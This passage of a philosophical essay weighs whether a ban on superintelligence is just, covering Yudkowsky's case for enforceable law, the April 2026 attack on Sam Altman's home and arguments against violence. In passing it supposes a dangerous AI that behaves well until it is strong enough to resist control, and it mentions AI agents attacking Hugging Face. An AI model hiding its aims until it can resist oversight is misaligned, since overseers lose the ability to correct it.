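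A reader who agrees with Huemer need not oppose a ban. Huemer accepts that people may sometimes use coercion to prevent a disaster, provided they use the minimum necessary, and his book defends laws that protect individual rights. If AI is dangerous enough, a narrow ban could pass his test. But on his principle, if the danger entitles the state to stop a laboratory by force, it is hard to see why it doesn't entitle a private person to do the same. Supporters of a ban who reject private violence need to find a relevant difference between the state and a private person.

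Kant's answer is also weaker when the force crosses a border. A British court has authority to settle disputes among people in Britain. But a British voter who wants her government to use force against a data centre in another country, one that has signed no relevant agreement, can't appeal to any authority over the people who work there. She has to argue as a private person would, from the right to defend oneself and others.

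The third premise is literally true, since laboratories don't intend to hurt anybody. But people may forcibly stop some acts that are not attacks. If a man lights a bonfire beside his neighbour's thatched roof, the neighbour may put it out over his protests, even if he means no harm. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that building AI is not the kind of thing other people may forcibly prevent. This premise becomes less plausible as the risk grows, though philosophers disagree about when exposing people to a risk wrongs them. Someone who thinks AI poses almost no danger may well find the argument sound. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, can agree with that person about every principle of coercion and still reject the conclusion.

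### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) is the fullest attempt to separate a ban from ordinary violence. Yudkowsky published the essay on 13 April, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. It opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that taxes are enforced with a gun, since people who refuse to pay are fined, then jailed, then shot if they try to escape. As a boy, Yudkowsky concluded that government is violence. He still thinks that laws depend on force, and writes that pretending a ban does not invoke it would be beneath his dignity.

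Yudkowsky now stresses the difference between lawful and lawless force. Lawful force is force that public authorities use under published rules that ordinary people can learn, and that people can avoid by complying. In a well-run state, public force comes from a short list of known sources, and someone who pays her taxes can expect not to be shot. A bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but people can plan their lives around a police force in a way they can't around bandits. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He would like Altman to fear nothing except the law, and to be able to escape even that by not building superintelligence.

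Yudkowsky also argues that only law could work. When a product endangers only customers who know the risks, he would leave the matter to them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can each make their own rules. A superintelligence in a data centre in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks superintelligence needs a treaty. He extends the replaceability argument from engineers to chief executives and whole companies. If one company failed, others would buy its chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, so he would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

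The same reasoning leads him to the most controversial part of the proposal, the use of military force against unmonitored data centres. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He stands by this in the new essay. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the great powers warn it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept that risk. He wants governments to state this policy plainly and early, because wars often start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. He also complains that opponents have invented quotations in which he proposes "nuking" data centres. A commenter pointed to a 2023 podcast in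 which he had imagined the United States and China agreeing to use nuclear weapons against a large Russian computing cluster, a remark he later withdrew.

Predictability makes a law easier to live under but doesn't make it just, as Yudkowsky himself says when he mentions peasants who must hand over two-thirds of their harvest. A gangster who charges every shop on the street a fixed fee on the first of the month is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid his violence by paying, but they still object because he has no right to the money. So Yudkowsky has shown why people have less to fear from a campaigner for a law than from an arsonist, but he has not shown that the law would be justified. He relies on the danger of AI to justify it.

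How much it matters that people can avoid the penalty also depends on what they must give up to do so. Yudkowsky calls the ban a very small addition to the list of things most people must not do, and describes the forbidden act as spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of his book with Soares, notes that they would also ban anyone from owning more than eight top AI chips without oversight, and make AI research a crime. A researcher could avoid prison under such a law, but she might have to give up her profession.

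An airstrike fits his description worst of all. A government outside the treaty can avoid one by closing its data centre, but the technicians and cleaners inside can't make that decision, and neither can people in the cities that a nuclear reply would hit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* raises the more general difficulty that no central authority stands over states to give them predictable and enforceable rules. Between states, warnings would have to take the place of published law.

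### When the state breaks the rules

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that predictable enforcement is better than vigilante violence but denied that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. The commenter cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament took up arms in 1642 against Charles I, who had raised money without its consent and jailed men who refused to lend him money. The commenter argued that Parliament was justified by its loyalty to rules the king was breaking, not by its position as part of the state. Governments can also use force capriciously, for instance by leaving prosecutors to choose whom to charge.

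In a modern example, a reader from Russia wrote that legislators there draft some laws so broadly that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like and call it the rule of law. Nobody can avoid that kind of force by complying. He wondered how a ban on superintelligence would work in such a country.

Both commenters are right that force used by officials is lawful in Yudkowsky's sense only if the officials follow the rules too. This matters for how legislators would write a ban. If a law forbids training above a stated number of calculations, a company can work out whether its training is legal, but if the law forbids "dangerous AI research", whoever enforces it decides what counts as dangerous.

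The English example gives less support to people who want to enforce a ban themselves, because Parliament claimed to defend existing law and no existing law forbids building superintelligence. People who use force to defend rules have also usually appointed themselves to interpret them, and Parliament's side soon broke the rules it claimed to defend. In December 1648 its army shut out the members who wanted to negotiate with the king, and the remaining members set up a new court to try him and had him beheaded.

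### Justifying a ban to people who reject it

Even a clear law, fairly applied, forces some people to live by a judgment they reject. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that citizens who use political power over one another owe each other reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. On this view, a Catholic majority should not ban divorce on the ground that the Pope condemns it, because that gives non-Catholics no reason to obey. Rawls applied this requirement mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so a ban on one technology might fall outside it. But imprisoning people for research comes close enough to restricting basic liberties that supporters of a ban would do well to offer such reasons.

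Rawls held that citizens should appeal to common sense and to scientific findings that are not controversial. Forecasts of human extinction are controversial, which seems to rule them out, but so is the forecast that AI will be safe. Supporters of a ban can argue from the disagreement itself, since nobody disputes that many experts, including leaders of AI companies, take the danger seriously. The 2025 statement organised by FLI has roughly this form, because people can agree that superintelligence should wait for a scientific consensus on safety without believing that it will kill them.

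The American philosopher Gerald Gaus set a stricter standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), where he argued that each person subject to a rule must have sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no rule. Suppose an activist prefers a ban to licensing, and licensing to no law. The founder of an AI company prefers licensing to no law, and no law to a ban. Licensing passes Gaus's test because both prefer it to no law, but a ban fails because the founder would rather have no law. Gaus counts the reasons people would have after thinking reasonably well, so the founder can't veto a ban out of greed or carelessness. But if she is still optimistic about AI after careful thought, the ban fails the test.

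The weak point in Gaus's test is its comparison of a ban with having no law. Without a law, the founder may expose the activist to a risk that he has good reason to reject, and she owes him no justification. If imposing a risk needs justifying as much as coercion does, he can veto her laboratory just as she can veto his ban, and the test gives no answer. Huemer rejects the whole approach on other grounds. He sees no reason to think that all reasonable people could agree on such terms, and he denies that the reasonableness of an agreement permits anyone to force it on those who decline. For example, an employer may not force an applicant to take a job, even if the offer is excellent.

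In a survey of 2,000 American adults that FLI ran in the autumn of 2025, a combined 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured the fast, unregulated development of the time. A YouGov poll for ControlAI, a British campaign group, found in January 2025 that 60 per cent of British adults would outlaw AI smarter than humans. Both FLI and ControlAI want strict limits on AI.

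These numbers are good evidence that a ban would not impose the fears of a small group on a public eager for superintelligence. They also matter in a democracy, where a legislature needs some reason to act. But they can't show that the minority has reason to accept the law, any more than the five friends' votes justify the robbery. Whether a founder's objection is sound doesn't depend on how many people share it, even when 64 per cent of the public disagree with her. Somebody who would outlaw superintelligence may also oppose jailing a researcher or bombing a foreign data centre to enforce the ban, and the people who live near that data centre had no part in either survey.

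### Does opposing a ban also impose something on others?

Supporters of a ban often answer the charge of coercion by arguing that opposing a ban is also coercive. If the laboratories carry on, billions of people must live with a danger they never accepted, so anyone who helps to defeat a ban imposes that danger on them. On this view, some people will have to live with a decision they reject whether or not a ban becomes law.

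Opponents of a ban can reasonably reply that supporters are asking the state to threaten people, whereas they are only asking it to leave people alone, and that any resulting harm would come from the laboratories. Most people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, and someone who votes against a speed limit at most allows the injuries that speeding drivers cause.

But the state also uses force when it permits AI development. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that property law is itself coercive, because officials use force to keep everyone but the owner out. The police enforced that law when they cut Stop AI's chain from OpenAI's door. People who favour the present law favour that use of force, so neither side opposes all coercion. The point is modest, because the police protect bakeries in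 the same way, and they can protect a business from trespassers without endorsing everything it does.

Yudkowsky's standard gives supporters of a ban a better argument. A laboratory director can avoid punishment by complying with the ban, but a bystander can do nothing to avoid an AI that escapes control. If it matters that people can avoid the force used against them, it should matter at least as much that they can avoid the risks other people impose on them.

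However, a ban would also impose losses that people could not avoid by complying with it, such as a delay in finding a cure for a patient's disease. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that a global ban would forbid eight billion people to explore a possible path to social justice. Another replied that it is not enough for some advanced AI to do good if the next one kills everybody. A passer-by who has no rope to throw to a drowning man does him no harm, but one who holds back a rescuer with a rope does. If AI really would cure the patient, a ban would resemble the second case, and supporters could not defend it by saying that withholding a benefit is not the same as doing harm.

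The positions of a ban's supporters and opponents are therefore only partly symmetrical. Both sides owe reasons to the people who would suffer if they got their way, and an opponent can't meet that duty just by pointing out that she has threatened nobody. But a supporter must answer for the threats she asks the law to make and the benefits they block, while an opponent must answer for a danger that other people create and that she wants the law to permit. A lobbyist whose company builds the AI can't say that only other people create the danger, because he is creating it too.

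### Speaking, voting and enforcing

A person who argues for a ban does not coerce anyone, because in Nozick's terms she has not threatened the laboratory director. She differs from a gang boss who asks a subordinate to burn down a shop, because the subordinate will obey, while a legislature or government can refuse her, as the British government did when members of Parliament backed a ban. Her responsibility grows with her influence, so a president's closest adviser bears more of it than one signatory among thousands. She also owes her listeners an honest account of what she is asking for, because a campaigner who mentions safety but not prison sentences invites people to support threats they have not considered. Yudkowsky deserves credit on this point for being blunt about airstrikes.

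Voting for a ban goes further than arguing for one, because voters exercise a small share of the power to make law. If a ban passed in a referendum by a million votes, no single voter would have changed the result. On Kutz's account of complicity, those who voted for it would still share responsibility, since each meant to help pass it. The American philosopher Jason Brennan concludes in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that citizens have no general duty to vote, but that those who do should have good grounds for thinking their choice serves the common good. A citizen who voted for a ban because she disliked chatbots would fail that test even if the ban turned out to be wise. Legislators bear more responsibility than voters because they choose the details, such as whether to fine companies or imprison engineers and whether to include a right of appeal.

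Enforcing a law means acting against particular people, as when an inspector seizes a company's chips or a jury sends an engineer to prison. Huemer thinks that government employees should refuse to carry out unjust laws and that jurors are wrong to convict under them. But if every inspector and juror applied a private estimate of the danger from AI, company directors couldn't know in advance what would land them in jail, and the ban would lose the predictability that Yudkowsky cites in its defence. It seems better for officials to enforce a law they think somewhat mistaken but refuse orders that are gravely wrong. An inspector who considers the compute threshold too low can report a breach with a clear conscience. A pilot ordered to bomb a data centre full of workers has a much harder decision, and he can't leave it to the voters who approved the treaty.

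## Violence and other means of winning a ban

Whoever attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026 acted on nobody's orders, unlike a pilot sent by a government to bomb a data centre under a treaty. Critics of the campaign for a ban said that the attacker had only taken its warnings seriously, and the campaigners had to explain why that was wrong. Some philosophers have since discussed ways to win a ban that involve no attack on anyone but still depend on people getting hurt.

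### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to California to kill Altman and was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning" that called for killing AI executives and investors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

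The motive is fairly clear from the court record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the document referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. A reader of Yudkowsky's April essay quoted another line from the complaint, in which the writer says that because he was urging others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to state charges that carry from 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If his lawyer is right, the case is weak evidence of what fear of AI leads mentally healthy people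 to do.

He had posted in the online forums of two campaign groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI, which rejects all law-breaking, condemned the attack without reservation. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages over about two years, moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, and he never held a role or attended an event. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that, according to Stop AI, he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting.

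Both groups also argued that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely by giving frightened people something to do. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Both effects are plausible, and one case can't show which is larger. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

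### Does belief in extinction justify violence?

*The Rational Conclusion*, an essay of April 2026, made a more serious charge than careless rhetoric: that anyone who thinks extinction nearly certain is committed to thinking violence justified. Others made the same charge on social media, often as a taunt. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collects examples from people who told campaigners to have the courage of their convictions or shut up. The argument needs four premises:

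1. Superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone if anybody builds it.
2. The people who run AI laboratories are responsible for that threat.
3. Anyone may use force, even deadly force, against people responsible for a threat to innocent lives, if the force is necessary, proportionate and likely to work.
4. Violence against the people who run AI laboratories would meet those conditions.

Critics who make this argument don't want anyone to act on its conclusion, which they consider monstrous. They infer that campaigners either don't believe their own claims about extinction or have a duty to stop making them. Yudkowsky replies that a claim isn't false merely because somebody might use it to argue for violence. That is right, but he still has to show which of the other premises is false.

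Believing the premise about extinction does not by itself justify acting on it. A man who shoots a stranger because he is certain, on poor evidence, that the stranger is carrying a bomb may be sincere, but he has still committed a terrible wrong. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99 per cent has to consider that many well-informed people put it far lower. Abortion offers a precedent. In 2009 Scott Roeder murdered George Tiller, a Kansas doctor who performed late abortions, and said he had done it to protect unborn children. Millions of Americans share Roeder's belief that abortion kills children, but leading anti-abortion groups condemned the murder. Their condemnation is no reason to doubt that they meant what they said about abortion.

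Responsibility is a harder matter. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that a person who is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even an unintended one, can become liable to defensive force, meaning that the force would not wrong him. Altman has been warned of the danger. But on a loose reading of McMahan's test, thousands of engineers, everyone who invests in AI and perhaps everyone who pays for a chatbot would be liable too. To avoid making targets of so many people, the test should require a closer link between the person and the harm. Nothing Altman does today will kill everyone unless many other people make further decisions, and any of them could decide differently. Anybody else in his house would have been an innocent bystander on every view.

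Proportionality compares the harm that force does with the harm it prevents. This test rules out little here, because almost any crime looks small beside the death of everyone. The necessity test rules out more, because it allows force only if nothing milder would work, and in April 2026 legislators had barely begun to consider a ban. Bills followed in two countries within months, and by November Altman himself was proposing limits on superintelligence. A person who expected disaster within a year might have thought this too slow, but he would still have needed a good reason to think that violence would be faster.

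### "It would not work"

Yudkowsky's main reply is that violence would not help. A parent whose child has cancer, he writes, has no reason to kill puppies, however certain the diagnosis, because that doesn't cure cancer. One commenter objected that the attacker probably saw Altman as a cause of the danger, so a better comparison would be someone who attacks cigarette smokers. Yudkowsky's point that other people and companies would carry on the work also holds against this version.

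*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence would increase the risk from AI. Frightened executives might rush development, and laboratories might cite security as a reason to shut out external auditors. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret meetings. China would probably refuse to deal with any movement linked to violence, and there can be no global ban without China. These are forecasts, but each describes the loss of something a ban would need.

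Campaigners often support the claim with statistics from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The book compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By that measure, 53 per cent of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap largely to the number of participants, since far more people will join a march than a guerrilla army, and a large crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers sent to stop it.

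Later critics have raised two main problems. The first is selection, since people may choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak and take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for factors such as regime type, but no list of controls can capture everything organisers know about their chances. The second is that small peaceful movements that the police crush in their first week are less likely to get into the data.

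The other problem is classifying campaigns as violent or non-violent. South Africa's struggle against apartheid combined boycotts and strikes with an armed wing, so either label leaves something out. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley looked at riots separately in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation across 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that peaceful campaigns had also become less successful, with only about a third succeeding since 2010, though violent ones had done even worse.

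Even if the 53 and 26 per cent were exactly right, they would describe mass movements against governments. A ban on AI is a change of policy, which campaigners mostly seek in democracies, and the attack on Altman's home was the act of one man. Three other kinds of study come closer:

| Study | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Max Abrahms, *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) | 28 groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations, with 42 policy aims | The groups achieved 7 per cent of their aims; those that mainly attacked civilians did worst |
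| Omar Wasow, *Agenda Seeding* (2020) | US counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s, with rainfall used to help separate cause from coincidence | Peaceful protest raised the Democratic vote; violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points |
| Orazani and colleagues (2021) | Meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests | Non-violent protest raised support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations; violent protest had no clear effect (−0.04) |

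A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited the meta-analysis, and another replied that such experiments miss intimidation, since a successful violent group can scare people out of criticising it. There is also contrary evidence from Los Angeles, where Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) found that voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that attacks on AI executives would bring a ban closer. It doesn't show that peaceful campaigning will succeed, and nobody has yet won a worldwide ban on a technology this profitable by any method.

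The case against violence shouldn't rest entirely on these studies. One commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* observed that people who favour terrorism are unlikely to point out the essay's errors. Its author admitted leaving out the best case for the other side, for fear that readers would take it out of context. That was sensible, but an argument deserves a little less confidence when it isn't safe to invite criticism of it. And if ineffectiveness were the only objection to violence, campaigners would have to reconsider murder whenever a new study came out.

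Philosophers also disagree about whether defensive force must have a chance of success to be justified. Daniel Statman (2008) discusses a woman who can't stop the men attacking her but fights back anyway. Most people think she does nothing wrong. Her case differs from the attack on Altman's home because the men are assaulting her as she fights and she hurts nobody else. But it suggests that the futility of using force is not always a complete objection to it.

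### Wrong even if it worked

Mowshowitz's second reply is that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He explains that campaigners dwell on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. Critics then unfairly accuse them of having no other objection. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people deceive themselves so easily about the greater good that anyone who finds a clever justification for doing something terrible should distrust the reasoning behind it.

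Another reason against violence, which doesn't depend on self-deception, is that if one person may kill because of his own forecast, so may everyone else. Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Mowshowitz reports that some of them have threatened AI's critics on this ground. They are as sure of their forecast as the campaigners are of theirs. A rule that allowed Altman's enemies to attack him would also allow a dying patient's brother to attack the author of a bill to ban superintelligence, and neither victim would get a hearing first.

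This also gives supporters of a ban the distinction they need between a state and a private person. A legislature has to hear the opposing forecast before it acts, and courts can check what it does.

Mowshowitz says that political violence is never acceptable. This claim is stronger than the argument requires, and most people would make an exception for the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. But Hitler was already murdering millions of people, not merely forecast to do so, and he had destroyed every lawful way to remove him. Critics of AI in 2026 can vote, sue, publish and stand for office.

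### Letting accidents happen

People who would never attack anyone may still be tempted to let a disaster happen so that the public will support a ban. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne discuss this idea in a paper on how humanity might survive AI. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred set out the reasoning in *Automation and Its Discontents*. The public is unlikely to support a ban until it sees AI do serious damage. Safety work prevents small accidents, so it also removes the warnings that might have led to a ban before a fatal accident. It might therefore be better to let accidents happen and then use them to argue for a ban.

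A simple calculation shows what this assumes. Suppose a ban would remove the risk of extinction entirely. The remaining risk is then

(1 − b) × r

where b is the chance of a ban and r is the chance of extinction without one. Say that with energetic safety work b is 20 per cent and r is also 20 per cent, which makes the total risk 16 per cent. If less safety work raised b to 40 per cent and r to 25 per cent, the total would fall to 15 per cent. But if b rose only to 30 per cent, the total would be 17.5 per cent, and the plan would have made extinction more likely. Nobody can estimate b or r closely enough to tell these cases apart. The sum also leaves out everyone who dies in the accidents.

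Sterri and Skjelbred first object that the plan exposes people to serious harm for a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the plan would work. They think the biggest problem is that there may be no serious warning, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to resist control. Even if accidents happen, companies can present a small one as a fault they have since fixed, and a very large one may come too late. The events of 2026 partly support their view. AI agents attacked Hugging Face that summer without campaigners needing to allow it, and by December neither the American nor the British government supported a ban.

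Using an accident that has already happened is different from letting one happen. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, many of them trapped behind a locked door. Campaigners used the outrage to win new safety laws, and they were right to. But if an inspector had noticed the locked door a month earlier and kept quiet because a fire would help to pass a bill, she would have betrayed the workers, even if the bill later saved a thousand lives.

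The American philosopher Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that harming people is harder to justify when a plan makes use of their suffering than when the harm is a side effect, which explains why such cases seem so bad. A researcher who leaves safety work because she thinks it speeds up AI may foresee more accidents, but she would be glad if none happened, whereas the inspector's plan fails unless someone is burned.

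### Letting unemployment do the work

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead of accidents. They argue that if AI replaces workers quickly enough, unions and small businesses could join an international movement strong enough to force a ban on frontier research. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch than a malfunction, and unions have far more members than AI safety groups.

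The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. When they disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people who stay unemployed may blame themselves for not retraining. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," the authors write. They therefore suggest that people worried about AI might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

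They admit that this is "ethically dubious" but think it better than exploiting accidents, because society already treats automation as a permissible way of harming people. A firm may replace its staff with machines if it gives them proper notice. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Automation is acceptable largely because it makes almost everyone better off in the long run, as they say, and a ban would cut off some of that benefit after the workers had already lost their jobs. A firm that buys a machine also gains nothing from its former employees' misery, whereas a campaigner who opposes unemployment support so that people will be angrier needs them to be miserable, which makes her similar to the factory inspector.

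The plan would also have to be secret. No union would trust people who had helped to destroy its members' jobs, so Sterri and Skjelbred imagine some activists speeding up automation while others build the coalition. They leave open whether anyone could organise this without the public finding out. Immanuel Kant proposed in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only while they don't know about it. Police can hide the date of a raid and still openly defend having a policy of raids. It's hard to imagine campaigners openly defending this plan to the workers whose jobs it had destroyed.

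The paper acknowledges other risks. Unemployment could push voters towards an authoritarian government, which might be less willing to cooperate on a treaty. It could also make skilled people angry enough to misuse AI, and raise the risk of war. The paper replies that slowing automation down would probably fail, and that without strong public support, a ban on using AI would only let more powerful systems build up in laboratories. Even if that's true, an angry public might ask for tariffs or a strongman rather than a ban on frontier research.

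When English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Beyond Misuse* finds that violence against technology commonly occurs when people see it causing concentrated harm, believe that institutions offer them no remedy, and can identify someone to blame. A campaign that deliberately increased the harm and then failed to win its ban would have created the first two conditions, and the third is already met because AI executives are well known.

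### What a campaigner may do

The secrecy of the automation plan suggests that one test of any campaign is whether its organisers could explain their plan to the people it affects. They needn't disclose every email or lobbying meeting. PauseAI's petitions pass easily, and so does the blockade of OpenAI, whose organisers wanted as much attention as possible.

The campaign should also not depend on other people getting hurt. Campaigners should not leave a danger in place, or oppose help for its victims, so that they can use the suffering to win support. They can still apply pressure by withholding their own labour, damaging their own health in a hunger strike, or describing a past accident in full detail.

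Finally, campaigners have to be willing to lose. They can try again after a defeat, and some will break minor laws openly and accept the penalty, but they may not turn to violence or sabotage because a vote went against them. Companies have to be willing to lose too. After the attack, Altman wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies, yet Platformer notes that OpenAI lobbied against a Californian safety bill and backed one in Illinois that would limit its own liability. Lobbying is lawful, but if companies made it impossible to regulate them by law, they would weaken one of the best arguments against violence, which is that their critics can seek change without it.

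Someone who expects superintelligence to kill her children within two years may find it intolerable to accept defeat in the campaign for a ban. Yet she would expect a patient who believes AI will cure him within two years to obey a ban that he would find just as intolerable.

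## When a risk to others may be forbidden

A parent who expects superintelligence to kill her children and a patient who expects it to cure him both want lawmakers to act on a prediction. Most discussions of what the law may forbid start from the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that the state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason.

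Mill's harm principle clearly covers a factory that is poisoning a river, but it is much less help with a laboratory that may never hurt anyone. Mill wrote in passing that "a definite risk of damage" to others also takes an act out of the sphere of liberty, so he didn't think a state must wait for the injury. But he gave no rule for how large the risk must be, or how to weigh it against the value of the act. The threshold has to fall somewhere between counting only actual harm, which would let off a drunk driver who gets home safely, and counting any chance of harm, which would let the state ban cooking because it might start a fire.

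### Nozick's problem with chances

Robert Nozick worked on this gap in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts from rights rather than harm. Each person has a boundary that others may not cross without her consent, and Nozick asks whether the law should forbid every such crossing or allow it if the victim receives full compensation, enough to leave her no worse off than before.

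Letting people do anything to others as long as they compensate them would be unfair, even where money can make up for the loss. If a man may take his neighbour's car by paying her just enough to make up for her loss, he keeps the whole gain from a deal she was entitled to bargain over. It would also frighten people. Somebody who breaks an arm in a fall and collects $2,000 may think himself lucky, but if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month" and promises to pay $2,000 afterwards, he will spend the month afraid. The attacker could compensate his victim for the fear, but nobody would compensate the people who were afraid but weren't attacked. No payment makes up for some injuries, above all death.

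Forbidding every crossing would be just as bad. People would live in fear of punishment for accidents, and many useful activities affect strangers whom nobody can identify or ask beforehand. An airline, for example, can't get permission from everyone a crashing plane might hit.

Nozick admits that theories of natural rights have no good way to draw the line when harm is only a chance. One possible rule is that an act violates a person's rights once the probability of harm multiplied by its size reaches some fixed level. But his tradition holds that stealing a penny violates someone's rights, which would put the level at a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is an expected harm of a penny, and a driver who overtakes a cyclist may well impose more than that. If the level were higher, small thefts would no longer count as violations. Nozick notes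 that trains may endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. A society may permit the trains and forbid the roulette because only the trains are valuable, but then somebody must have the authority to judge what is valuable.

A society can forbid a risky activity, allow it if those who engage in it compensate the people they injure, or allow it if they compensate everyone they endanger. Nozick thinks compensating everyone endangered would be fairest but usually far too cumbersome. The American legal philosopher Charles Fried had suggested a simpler arrangement, a pool of normal risks in which people let others endanger them slightly in return for the same freedom. This explains why drivers needn't pay pedestrians for endangering them, although Nozick observes that it is unfair to children who die before they have had the chance to endanger others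 in return.

Superintelligence does not fit into Fried's pool, because a herder in Mongolia cannot expose OpenAI's shareholders to a comparable danger in return. Compensating only the injured also fails, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. The remaining options are to forbid the work or to pay everyone in advance.

### What developers would be owed

Nozick thinks that people who forbid a risky act sometimes have to compensate those they stop. His example is an epileptic who is barred from driving. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a country that depends on cars he loses a great deal so that other people can be a little safer. Nozick concludes that the people made safer should pay for his taxis. If they would rather let him drive than pay, their added safety was not enough to justify his loss.

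But Nozick denies that a man must pay compensation when he stops somebody from playing Russian roulette on him. He also thinks a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing for stopping a dangerous but efficient manufacturing process. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive ends up worse off than people normally are, because nearly everyone drives, whereas the factory owner has lost only his most profitable option and can earn a living in other ways. Nozick calls the epileptic's kind of loss a disadvantage and would require compensation only for that.

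On this test most AI developers would be owed little compensation. A founder who can't build superintelligence can still sell chatbots or start another business, and her investors would have lost money on a risk they chose to take. An engineer who had to move to ordinary software would earn less but still be better off than most people. A researcher would have a stronger claim if a broad ban made her whole profession illegal, since Nozick suggests that a person may be owed something if the forbidden activity is the only way he can earn a living. A government could reasonably pay for her retraining.

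Some states have been more generous than Nozick requires. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid owners for the guns they surrendered, though many had bought them only for sport. Buying up specialised chips on the same terms would cost far more, but it would weaken the complaint that a few companies were bearing the cost of everybody's safety. The payments would do nothing for patients waiting for a cure. Nozick's principle covers only the people a ban stops from acting, not those who would have benefited from their actions.

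The principle has a well-known weakness, which Nozick himself points out. Whether an activity is normal depends on how one describes it. Russian roulette could be described as having fun, which everyone may do, and a laboratory could describe training a superintelligence as doing research or running a business. Later criticisms are broader. *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz, 1978) calls Nozick's treatment of risky acts that are not attacks "radically mistaken" and traces the mistake to his method of reasoning from a world without a state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that the larger project the principle belongs to fails at every step. A reader can accept both criticisms and still think that an epileptic who is forbidden to drive should be compensated for his taxi fares.

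### Apocalypse insurance

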